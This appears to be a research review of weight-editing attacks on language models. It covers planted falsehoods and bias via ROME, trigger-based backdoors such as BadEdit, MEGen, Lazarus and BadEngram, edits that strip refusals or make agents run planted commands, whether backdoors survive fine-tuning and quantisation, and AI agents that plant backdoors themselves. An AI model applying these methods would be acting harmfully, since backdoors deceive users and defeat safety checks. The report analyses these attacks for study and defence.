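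With ROME, common-knowledge and specialised claims did about equally well on reworded questions and differed most on related ones. A specialised falsehood is therefore less likely to appear when a user asks about the subject under another name, which partly offsets the advantage of being harder to notice. Results also varied widely between models. ROME's success rate on direct questions about common knowledge was 90 per cent on Llama 3 8B but only 45 per cent on Alpaca 7B.

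Chen and colleagues then planted prejudiced statements, such as that the poor performer in mathematics is female. To test that statement, they described a girl and a boy joining a mathematics class and asked the model which gender the poor performer was. With ROME, the average share of answers that matched the planted prejudice rose from 34 to 93 per cent for statements about gender and from 30 to 93 per cent for those about race. The scores rise in steps of 4 points for gender and 3.7 for race, which suggests that each test had only about 25 items.

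Using ROME to plant one sentence about gender in Llama 3 8B increased biased answers to questions about gender and most other topics, including race, religion and sexual orientation. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and didn't give enough information to identify the right person, so any answer other than "unknown" counted as biased. Fine-tuning also increased bias generally, while in-context editing had much less effect.

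Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic effect on the model's fairness. But the edit replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, so the model may instead have become more willing to name someone whenever a question has this form, which the score also counts as bias. Either way, the attack would be easier to detect, because the model would do worse on a standard bias test.

Single edits to Llama 3 8B made little difference to its scores on tests of general ability. After edits that used ROME to plant misinformation, the average score fell from 62.4 to 61.1 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8 to 35.2 per cent on a test of factual questions. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes changed the scores by similar amounts. Chen and colleagues concluded that ordinary users would find it hard to tell a maliciously edited model from an unedited one, or from one edited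 with good intentions.

The tests were not very sensitive, however. A model that guessed would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. The unedited model scored 99.6 per cent on school mathematics problems, well above the score of the much larger Llama 3 70B in Arditi and colleagues' tests, so this version of the mathematics test may have been unusually easy or generously marked.

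### Tests on newer models

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent replication, with edits to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. ROME planted 87 to 99 per cent of the false facts. General test scores for Llama 3 8B again barely changed. After misinformation edits, its BoolQ score fell from 62.2 to 61.1 per cent, and its score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.2 to 83.9.

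But they also checked facts outside the intended scope of each edit, and ROME left only 41 to 50 per cent of these answers unchanged. These questions are probably more closely related to the edited facts than the questions in a general test. An edit can therefore do substantial damage to the model's answers about related facts while its general scores barely change, though a tester who happened to ask about the right subject might notice.

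The planted facts also had limited influence on multi-step reasoning. In one test on Llama 3 8B, ROME inserted all the false facts, but the share of multi-step questions answered in line with them rose only from 15.6 to 21.0 per cent. Edits that imitated real changes over time reached 45.6 per cent on a separate set of questions. Mao and colleagues suggest that models take up new information more readily when it is plausible.

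Not all of their evidence is independent, because their scores for general ability after bias edits match Chen and colleagues' to the last digit. All three groups, including Han and colleagues, made their weight edits to models released in 2024 or earlier with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Mao and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but only by putting the false information in the prompt. Researchers have done little to test whether a single planted falsehood would go unnoticed in a large current model, especially one that reasons at length or searches the web.

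Rank-one edits may also be poorly suited to planting elaborate falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares prompts and AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that all support the same falsehood. The researchers wanted to implant facts with several parts, which a single-sentence edit cannot express. Without certain precautions, the fine-tuned model mentioned the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions, which could reveal the attack.

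The strongest evidence from a current model concerns a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, not a planted false fact. Zeng and colleagues planted the behaviour by changing six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, and the edited model scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a test of computer tasks.

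## Can an edit stay inactive until a chosen signal appears?

A planted falsehood appears whenever someone asks about its subject, so the attacker depends on testers not asking. A backdoor gives the attacker more control because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare word.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, divide a backdoor attack into two stages. The attacker first plants the backdoor, then activates it by getting the trigger into the model's input. Many attackers plant it by training the model on poisoned examples. An attacker who can compute a weight edit instead may need far fewer examples and much less computation.

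### How to measure a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.
- The false-trigger rate, or leakage, is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears anyway.
- Preserved performance is how closely the edited model matches the original on ordinary tasks.

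A high success rate means little without the other two. A model that gave the planted answer to every question would have a perfect success rate, but users would quickly notice the problem.

Leakage is hard to measure because it should be rare. Suppose a tester runs n inputs without the trigger and sees no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 2,000 runs without a leak, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.15 per cent. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would have 1,500 leaks a day.

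### From poisoned data to edited weights

Gu and others introduced backdoors in 2017 by poisoning the training data of image classifiers so that a small patch in a picture made the classifier give the wrong label. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, applied the idea to pretrained language models, altering the weights so that a backdoor appeared once the victim had fine-tuned the model. Their best method reached success rates of up to 100 per cent, even when the attacker had neither the victim's training data nor the training settings. They also proposed a defence that looks for trigger words by comparing how common each word is with how it affects the model's answer, and called for ways to check that pretrained weights are genuine, like those that exist for other software.

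Kurita and colleagues planted their backdoors through training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong and colleagues planted theirs in an image classifier by editing its weights directly, without poisoned data or retraining.

Poisoned training needs many examples to work reliably, and it can damage a large language model's other abilities. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 XL, using a task in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The attack succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on all 67,349 poisoned examples, and 73.7 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on 15. In both cases the model also lost about a quarter or more of its score on an unrelated question-answering test.

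### A trigger treated as a fact

Li and colleagues treated the backdoor as a fact to insert. Their method, BadEdit, puts the trigger where ROME and MEMIT put the subject, and the attacker's chosen response where they put the object. If the edit works, the edited layer turns the trigger's key into an output that makes the chosen response likely.

A trigger is harder to insert than a fact because it has to work in any text. ROME can represent a subject with a single averaged key, but a trigger's key varies widely with the text around it. BadEdit therefore takes a separate key and value from each of 15 poisoned examples and uses MEMIT's formula to compute a change that fits them. It computes a second change from unpoisoned examples, for which the model should still give the right answer, and adds the two together:

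Δ = Δ(backdoor) + Δ(clean)

The second term helps the model to keep doing its task normally when the trigger is absent.

Li and colleagues tested four tasks on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When the trigger was present, the models were meant to call every film review negative, file every news story under sport, give Hungarian as everyone's mother tongue and express a low opinion of any topic. Success rates were 96 to 100 per cent on all four tasks. The unedited models almost never gave the target answers, except on the opinion task, where GPT-J was already negative 6.7 per cent of the time. The edit took about two minutes for GPT-2 XL and six for GPT-J. On three other models, Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, success rates ranged from 92 to 100 per cent.

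The edits did little damage to ordinary performance. GPT-J's score on the unrelated question-answering test went from 55.6 to 55.5. Its accuracy on film reviews without the trigger went from 64.2 to 64.3 per cent, and from 92.7 to 92.6 per cent when the prompt included a few solved examples. The second result is better evidence, because 64 per cent is not far above chance when there are only two labels, which leaves little room for accuracy to fall. Li and colleagues did not report a separate false-trigger rate, but their scores on ordinary inputs are a partial check, since a false trigger would usually produce a wrong answer.

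The attacker cannot control how a victim words a request, and changes to the prompt made the attack less reliable. On film reviews, the attack's success rate on GPT-J fell from 100 to 92.5 per cent when Li and colleagues changed the prompt's layout, and to 58.3 per cent when they asked for the label "Bad" instead of "Negative". At best, two common English words used as triggers reached success rates of 86 to 92 per cent on GPT-2 XL, while rarer words and phrases reached at least 94. Li and colleagues suspect that common words already have too many other uses in the model. But a rare word is easier for a person or a filter to notice.

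### Free text and concepts

BadEdit mostly made models produce a fixed label or word. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) was designed to make a model carry out the user's task and then add harmful content in its own words. Its trigger is also less conspicuous. A second language model suggests words that fit the user's instruction, and the attacker keeps the one that least disturbs the instruction's meaning and fluency.

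Qiu and colleagues edited the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with 5 to 30 examples and at most about four minutes per edit. They checked for the planted content with a keyword search, then with GPT-4, then by hand. On news summaries, the success rate was 92 to 98 per cent and the false-trigger rate was at most 1.4 per cent. A standard score for the quality of ordinary summaries fell only from 28.0 to about 27.5. In one triggered summary, the model introduced a retired baseball player and then called him a dangerous man who should be in custody.

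Other text in the prompt could weaken the trigger. The attack succeeded at least 99.8 per cent of the time when users only asked for the topic of a news story, but between 66.7 and 98.6 per cent of the time when the prompt also contained solved examples.

In Concept-ROT, Grimes and others (2025) extended this kind of edit to concept triggers, so that a prompt about a chosen subject can activate the backdoor without containing any particular word. Attackers can also create such triggers by poisoning training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that insert a concept into training examples that share a chosen label, so that the model associates the two. A filter for rare words would not catch a concept trigger, but users may set off the backdoor by raising the subject innocently, which makes it harder to keep hidden.

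Three further methods, JailbreakEdit, DualEdit and SteerEdit, use a trigger to remove refusals. According to Zeng and colleagues, they edit MLP weights so that a harmful request containing the trigger pushes the residual stream towards compliance or away from refusal. The model should still refuse harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test could miss the change.

### Neurons that wait for a trigger

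MEMIT-style edits spread a planted response across whole matrices, and Zeng and colleagues note that the attacker loses exact control over the wording as the response gets longer. This is a bigger problem for a computer command than for an insult, because one wrong character can stop a command from running. Their own method, Lazarus, is designed for AI agents, which are models connected to software that carries out the commands they write. A short command can fetch and run a longer program, so the possible damage depends more on the agent's permissions than on the length of the planted text.

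Lazarus reassigns neurons that barely affect the model's normal predictions. To find them, Zeng and colleagues silenced groups of neurons in the last MLP layer and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed on ordinary text. Their measure was the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the change, and the sum runs over all tokens. Identical probabilities give a KL of zero. One of the models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, was built for command-line work and has over 12,000 neurons in this layer. Silencing 128 of them produced an average KL below 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, the average shift in probability is then at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2 percentage points.

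The attack gives a few of these dormant neurons new weights. As in older models, each neuron adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, but many newer models compute the activation aᵢ from two input vectors:

aᵢ = silu(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

The silu function maps large negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the vector gᵢ works as a gate. Lazarus sets the gate to open when the trigger is present and to stay nearly shut otherwise. It also sets vᵢ so that the neuron strongly favours one chosen token.

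Each planted neuron supplies one token of the response. The first reacts to the trigger, the second reacts to the trigger followed by the first planted token, and so on. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven neurons. Zeng and colleagues proved that such an edit exists under certain conditions. The main condition for leaving ordinary predictions almost unchanged is that a straight boundary can separate the stream at each planted step from the stream at every other planted step and in ordinary text.

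To see whether this was realistic, they trained simple classifiers on the stream just before the last MLP layer. These distinguished triggered from untriggered text with more than 96 per cent accuracy in all three models. But similar classifiers also did better than chance on text that stopped before the trigger appeared. The kind of task evidently helps predict whether the trigger will appear, so an edit might respond partly to the task instead of the trigger.

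The simplest version of Lazarus calculates the new weights directly, without training. It could disturb ordinary predictions badly, with an average KL of 2.8 in one of the Nemotron tests. A few hundred steps of gradient training on only the chosen neurons, a tiny part of the model, reduced this to 0.002.

### How well Lazarus works

Zeng and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger, one in the user's request and one in text that appears while the agent works, such as a program's output. The planted command was harmless and only printed a marker. The table gives results for the second kind of trigger.

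| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | Success (%) | Observed leakage (%) | Average KL on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0 | 0.002 |

On Nemotron, 23 examples were enough to plant the command, and further examples mainly reduced the effect on ordinary predictions. On Qwen, the larger model, the attack needed far more examples and still failed about one time in six. Part of this failure seems to come from unfamiliar settings. The attack on Qwen succeeded on 98.2 per cent of held-out examples from the same collection as the training data, but the final test added new tasks and an agent program not used in training.

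Agent programs require different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing, so Zeng and colleagues made a larger edit to Qwen, with 60 neurons and examples in 15 formats. It succeeded 74.8 and 26.2 per cent of the time with two agent programs whose formats had appeared in training, and 40.0 per cent of the time with a third whose format had not. In the weakest case, 88 of the 96 failures contained the right command but had mistakes in the surrounding text. An attacker who knows which agent program the victim uses therefore has a considerable advantage.

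The edits reduced Qwen's ordinary ability only slightly. The table compares the original model with two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger, on prompts without the trigger.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 mathematics (%) | AIME 2026 mathematics (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 computer tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 65.8 | 46.6 |
| Trigger in the request | 57.5 | 65.4 | 42.0 |
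| Trigger met while working | 60.4 | 65.8 | 42.0 |

Both edited versions solved four fewer of the 88 Terminal-Bench tasks than the original. Each version attempted each task only once, which gives a typical random error of about 5 points, so the difference could be chance or a small real loss.

Most of the success and leakage rates measure next-token predictions on recorded text, not the behavior of agents acting freely. Zeng and colleagues gave the edited model records of models at work, cut off at each point, and checked which token it predicted next. As in the teacher-forced tests of edited facts, the model did not have to continue from its own output.

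In a smaller test, Nemotron wrote its own text, for up to two responses from each starting point. The planted command appeared in 98.9 per cent of runs when the trigger was in the request and in 98.7 per cent when the model met it while working, close to the rates from recorded text. But in the second case, about three of the 2,169 runs without the trigger (0.14 per cent) also produced the command. The test on recorded text had found no leaks in the same number of runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14 per cent. Neither test shows what would happen when an agent works for hours and each of its actions changes what it reads next.

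### Other little-used parts of a model

Attackers can also hide a backdoor in larger components that ordinary inputs rarely use. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Zeng and colleagues cite BadMoE, a 2025 attack that places the backdoor in rarely used experts and changes the router so that triggered inputs reach them.

*BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on Engram, a newer design that gives a model a memory made of large tables of learned vectors. Short sequences of tokens select entries from the tables, and gates control how strongly those entries affect the model's internal vectors. The attack plants the backdoor in this memory after training and leaves the model's conventional weights unchanged. In a controlled test model, it had a success rate of 96.6 per cent and a false-trigger rate of 0.1 per cent,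 with 99.6 per cent accuracy on clean inputs. Restoring the original table entries or closing the gates reduced the success rate to 0.32 per cent or less, which is good evidence that the backdoor works through the memory.

The attack was less successful at making models comply with harmful requests. With a separately trained model for each test, it succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time on HarmBench and 64.0 per cent on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. When the backdoor was meant to be inactive, the rates were 0.9 and 0.0 per cent. Someone who compared only the conventional weights with a trusted copy would find nothing wrong.

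### Whether a backdoor survives later changes

People who download a model often change it before using it, for example by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory). Any of these steps could accidentally damage a backdoor.

Fine-tuning is the best-studied case. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their backdoored models on clean data, using either the full training set for the same task or a general set of instructions. The table gives the success rates before and after fine-tuning.

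| Task | Later training | GPT-2 XL, before (%) | GPT-2 XL, after (%) | GPT-J, before (%) | GPT-J, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Same task | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
| News topics | Same task | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 85.1 |
| Mother tongues | General instructions | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Opinions | General instructions | 96.4 | 82.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 |

The form of the gradient helps to explain why so much survived. For an example with key k and error vector e, the gradient for the edited matrix is ekᵀ. With a step size of η, the output for the trigger's key, k∗, then changes by

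−ηe(k · k∗)

If ordinary keys are almost at right angles to the trigger's key, the product k · k∗ is close to zero and the training barely changes the backdoor. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly for this reason, since clean training data seldom contains them. But training also changes the lower layers, which can alter the trigger's key and weaken the backdoor.

Qiu and colleagues retrained their edited Llama 2 model with QLoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less memory. The success rate afterwards was 91.6 to 94.0 per cent on film reviews and 94.7 to 98.2 per cent on news topics, with no false triggers. This is a milder test, because QLoRA leaves the existing weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which can counteract the edit but not overwrite it.

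Studies differ on whether backdoors planted by training survive later training. Zhou and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can easily erase them, but Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and others in which they persisted through further safety training. They also cite Hu and others (2026), who poisoned pretraining data to make agents run planted commands and found that the behaviour survived later training on clean data. Whether a backdoor survives probably depends on the model, the trigger and the amount of later training. Li, Qiu and their colleagues tested edited backdoors on models of up to 7 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or earlier.

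Lazarus might resist fine-tuning well, because a neuron that is almost always inactive on the training data receives almost no gradient. But its gates depend on the outputs of all the earlier layers, and even small changes there could stop them from opening. In their main experiments, Zeng and colleagues don't train the edited models further, so the results don't show whether Lazarus resists fine-tuning. A defender could also remove neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and then fine-tune the remaining model. Zeng and colleagues accept that their planted neurons are candidates for such pruning, but note that this doesn't establish whether a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

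There is much less evidence on merging, but arithmetic gives some idea of its effects. Averaging an edited model with a clean copy of the original halves the effect of a change to one matrix, like ROME's. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the output for (1, 0) would become (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A Lazarus neuron could lose more, because its contribution is the product of a gate, a second input and an output vector. If its original weights were small compared with the planted ones, averaging would roughly halve all three factors and leave about an eighth of the contribution. The backdoor would then work only if the planted token had originally scored far above the alternatives.

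Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited number of levels. With 16 levels spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.13 apart. If an edit changes each weight by 0.01, most weights will stay at the same level after rounding, but about one in thirteen will move to the next. Across thousands of weights, these moves can preserve much of the edit's combined effect, mixed with rounding errors. The QLoRA results support this a little, because the method keeps the original weights at reduced precision during training. However, Qiu and colleagues did not test the effect of rounding separately, and a backdoor that depends on a narrow margin could behave differently in the full-precision model and the quantised copy.

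## How much expertise does weight editing need now that AI models can do it?

The researchers who devised ROME, BadEdit and Lazarus had to work out which weights to change and how to calculate the change. Anyone who can run their code can repeat such edits, but the code covers only the kinds of edit they designed it for. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that a general-purpose AI model could plan and make edits itself. They used the term "weight-space programming" for using a language model to read and write another network's weights without gradient training.

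Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, is mainly about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra identified which games small networks had learned to play, repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5 per cent of its weights, and wrote new game-playing networks. It also edited a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights (0.016 per cent). The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

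### How a small edit raised a mathematics score

The edit probably taught Qwen no mathematics. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) say that the gain came from stopping the model from looping. A model that writes out its reasoning can repeat the same doubts until it reaches the length limit, and then it gets no marks for a problem it might have solved. The team spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute checking the MIT claims, but relied on other critics for this explanation of the gain.

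Curtis Pyke pointed out in a blog post that the gain also shrank sharply under other sampling settings (the rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities). A model that always picks the most likely token can easily get stuck in a loop, and a little randomness may get it out without any edit.

A fixed algorithm can make the same kind of repair. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, used the fact that many reasoning models produce a special marker when they stop thinking and begin their answer. The marker has its own row of weights, w, in the model's last matrix, and its score is w · h, where h is the residual stream. The algorithm runs the model on a few practice problems and averages the stream over the passages where the model repeats itself, which gives a vector μ. Adding a multiple of μ to w would make the marker likelier in those passages,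 but it might also cut normal reasoning short. The algorithm therefore first removes the part of μ that also occurs in normal reasoning:

d = μ − QQᵀμ

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the average streams from normal reasoning and finished answers. The algorithm scales d to length 1 and replaces w with w + γd, where γ sets the strength of the edit. Another term lowers the marker's score once the model has finished reasoning.

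In two dimensions, suppose normal reasoning points along (1, 0) and μ = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of μ that lies along normal reasoning leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. With γ = 5, the marker's score rises by 4 in a looping passage, multiplying its odds by about 55, and stays the same in normal reasoning.

On 125 MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 1,408 tokens per answer, Yao's algorithm raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score from 9.6 to 29.6 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 14.1 to 52.3 per cent. A large gain of this kind therefore doesn't require an AI editor. The limits and problems differ from those in the MIT test, so these figures don't show which method is better.

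The benefit also depends on the length limit. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a refined version of the edit levelled off near 67 per cent on MATH-500 with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Forcing the unedited model to stop reasoning at a set point gave higher scores but used more than twice as many tokens.

### Programs written as weights

The game networks are stronger evidence that Astra can write weights. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a description and the source code of simplified Atari games and asked for all of a small network's weights in a single reply. It had no tools to run code or test the result. For Breakout, Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights that scored 517. A network with the same structure scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good play. That baseline was probably weak, because another group reported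 about 679 with a tuned version of the same training method, though its scoring may have differed.

Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout test three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They also tested two other games. Astra did slightly better on Asterix than in the MIT test, and scored about half as much on Seaquest. To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they asked it to write networks for two new versions of Breakout, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either. Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, but in five of nine runs it used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never wrote the weights.

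They concluded that the models first design a program and then compile it into weights. Astra's Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights and uses 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, and some reach 1,000. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives nearly every weight a nonzero value, with a typical size of 0.08.

Large weights make neurons work like switches. For example, let x be how many columns to the right of the paddle the ball will land, and let a neuron compute 1,000x and replace negative results with zero. Its output is zero if the ball will land on the paddle or to its left, and at least 1,000 if it will land to the right. The next layer can use this output as a yes or no.

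Goworek and colleagues tested their explanation by asking Astra and Opus 5.5 to turn the network back into Python code, without running it or simulating the game. Both programs' moves matched the network's in all 49,189 game positions tested. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks, and that two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

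Earlier models could already write a program to play a game, but they couldn't write network weights to do the same. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but the network whose weights it wrote scored only about 31. The new ability is therefore translating a program into weights. This has limited practical value for playing games, because every model's programs still beat its networks.

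Recognising handwritten digits is a different kind of task, because nobody can write down a few simple rules for it. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier under the same conditions, without seeing any of the images. Its three networks got 55.7, 47.2 and 46.0 per cent of the test images right, an average of about 50 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. But a simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit scored 82 per cent, and an ordinary trained network scored 97 per cent. Astra's networks did well on 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

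### How much a model can learn by reading weights

Editing someone else's network also requires some understanding of the weights already in it. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra and Opus 5.5 could identify the game a network plays from its weights alone. Each model was right 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

Most of this information comes from the first layer. Each weight there belongs to a known square of the game board and a known kind of object, and the software engineer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn these weights into a readable map. With models that the Turing researchers trained on new games, Astra worked out where things were but missed most of the rules. It correctly named a version of Whac-A-Mole in all three runs but described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when one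 of the actions hits the mole. In another game, it inferred the purpose of the shooting actions in only one run of three.

Ahmed found a similar pattern when Opus 5.5 read image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus could do accurate calculations on the first and last layers, and it correctly inferred from one network's stored statistics that training had stopped after about three updates. But it tended to assume that the network had been trained on a famous dataset. It mistook a classifier of satellite photographs for one trained on animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the output labels on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Opus still found which outputs belonged together but gave them the wrong names. Most of these tests were single runs on one model, so they provide little evidence about Astra.

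Critics also objected to the MIT researchers' claim that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal, a software developer, noted that only three of the experiments used the raw weights alone. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could run Python code, and in the Qwen experiment it could also run the model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said the work was nothing spooky, just old-school interpretability research that Astra was surprisingly good at. Goworek and colleagues add that the MIT group ran most conditions only once. Their own study has similar limits, since most of its results are based on one to five runs. Opus 5.5 and Astra also wrote most of its code, which nobody outside the team has reviewed.

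Whether the AI model needs tools matters less to someone who wants to edit a model. An attacker would usually have Python and could run the target model as often as they liked, so tests without tools probably underestimate what the AI model could do for them.

### Backdoors written on request

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether AI models could plant a backdoor from a description in plain English. They gave five AI editors the weights of a target model, a trigger and the answer the model should give when the trigger was present. The editors received no examples of the task and could not run the target or compute gradients. The researchers tested each edited model only after its editor had finished, and gave the editor no feedback.

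The three small targets were a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, ResNet-18 (an image classifier with about 11 million weights), and Qwen2.5-0.5B (a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories). In the table of results, "success" means the attack success rate.

| Editor | Digits: success (%) | ResNet-18: success (%) | ResNet-18: ordinary accuracy (%) | Qwen: success (%) | Qwen: ordinary accuracy (%) |
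|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6 | 1.3 | 92.0 | 0.9 | 94.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 90.5 | 100 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 83.5 | 0.9 | 94.5 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 100 | 85.8 | 0.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 | 1.3 | 91.6 | 1.0 | 94.8 |

All five editors could backdoor the digit network, and Astra did it by changing six weights. Only Astra succeeded on the language model, where it changed 119,300 weights, about 0.02 per cent of the total. False triggers rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.95 per cent of ordinary articles on other subjects. Four edits worked on ResNet-18, and DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights of these but did the most harm to ordinary accuracy.

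The language-model result is narrow. Qwen2.5-0.5B is tiny by current standards, and the researchers took the most probable of four labels as its answer rather than having it write text. The trigger was always the same word, placed at the end of the article, just before the part of the prompt where the model chooses a label. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on its own failed edit suggest using this fixed position to detect the trigger. If Astra's edit also relies on that position, the backdoor might fail when the word appears elsewhere.

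Wang and colleagues also lack complete records of how many requests each editor received. The table covers only the models they got back, so it doesn't show how often a new request would work or how often an editor would refuse. An attacker could try several times, but would need a way to recognise a successful edit.

Poisoned fine-tuning also reached a 100 per cent success rate on the same language model, with slightly lower ordinary accuracy. The AI editor therefore doesn't make the attack more effective in this case, but the attacker no longer needs to prepare poisoned examples and run the training. The researchers didn't measure whether it also saves computing power.

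At least one example involves a model that writes text. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel et al., 2026) mentions that Penha used Google's Gemini to plant a backdoor in Qwen3.5-0.8B, after which the model gave a chosen reply to a harmless question about the weather.

### Agents that can test their own edits

Dabholkar and colleagues tested harder targets and gave the AI editors much more help. They used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to backdoor five vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Three check images for forbidden content, and two answer questions about text in images. The largest has 4.3 billion parameters.

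Each agent had to design a weight edit and a hidden pattern so that the model would call a forbidden image safe, or output a chosen string, whenever the image contained the pattern. The pattern could change the brightness of each pixel by at most 4 levels, too little for a person to notice.

The attacks on the content checkers succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time across three test sets, and those on the document readers 78 to 100 per cent. Scores on ordinary inputs changed by no more than 2 percentage points. Each successful run cost about $10 to $30 in AI model fees, and those on the content checkers took 1 to 2.5 hours. The success rate was lowest on receipts, where the attack often failed on tall, narrow images. In those cases, the trigger still spoiled the answer but didn't produce the exact string intended.

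The agents often arrived at much the same design as Lazarus, in which little-used neurons each supply one token of the planted reply. They had no internet access, so they must have worked the design out themselves or drawn on what the underlying models had learned in training.

These agents worked under very different conditions from the editors in Wang and colleagues' tests. They had Python, sample images and a scoring program that reported how well each attempt worked on images they could not see. In the attacks on content checkers, they ran the target model about 2,200 to 3,600 times. The researchers had also given them a written procedure, from inspecting the model to testing and revising each edit. The claim that a person can plant a backdoor by "asking an agent to do it" leaves out this preparation, though other people could now reuse it.

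Anthropic's safety filters blocked only one run, in which Mythos 5.2 was working on the smallest content checker. The researchers had presented the job to the agents as an ordinary editing task, so the result doesn't show how the filters would treat an openly malicious request.

The study also tested whether quantisation removes such backdoors. In one edited content checker, the backdoor kept a 100 per cent success rate at 8-bit and 4-bit precision. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model's ordinary answers changed too, sometimes so badly that it produced only malformed text. The unedited models still worked at the same precision. A user who quantised one of the damaged models would therefore probably notice a fault, but would not know that someone had tampered with the model.

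### Repairs are harder

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports less impressive results for AI editors. Across 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters, it found that agents can read small networks and write working ones, but "cannot yet patch language models". The repair tasks include stopping a small language model from repeating itself and making a model less sycophantic.

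They gave each attempt a score between 0 and 1:

score = g × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

Here g is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and D is the damage to the model's other abilities. The last two factors reduce the score by up to 10 per cent each, one for the size of the edit, u, and the other for the computing used, c. A perfect repair that lowers another test score by 10 percentage points therefore gets at most 0.8. The table gives average scores for two of the five AI models tested.

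| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
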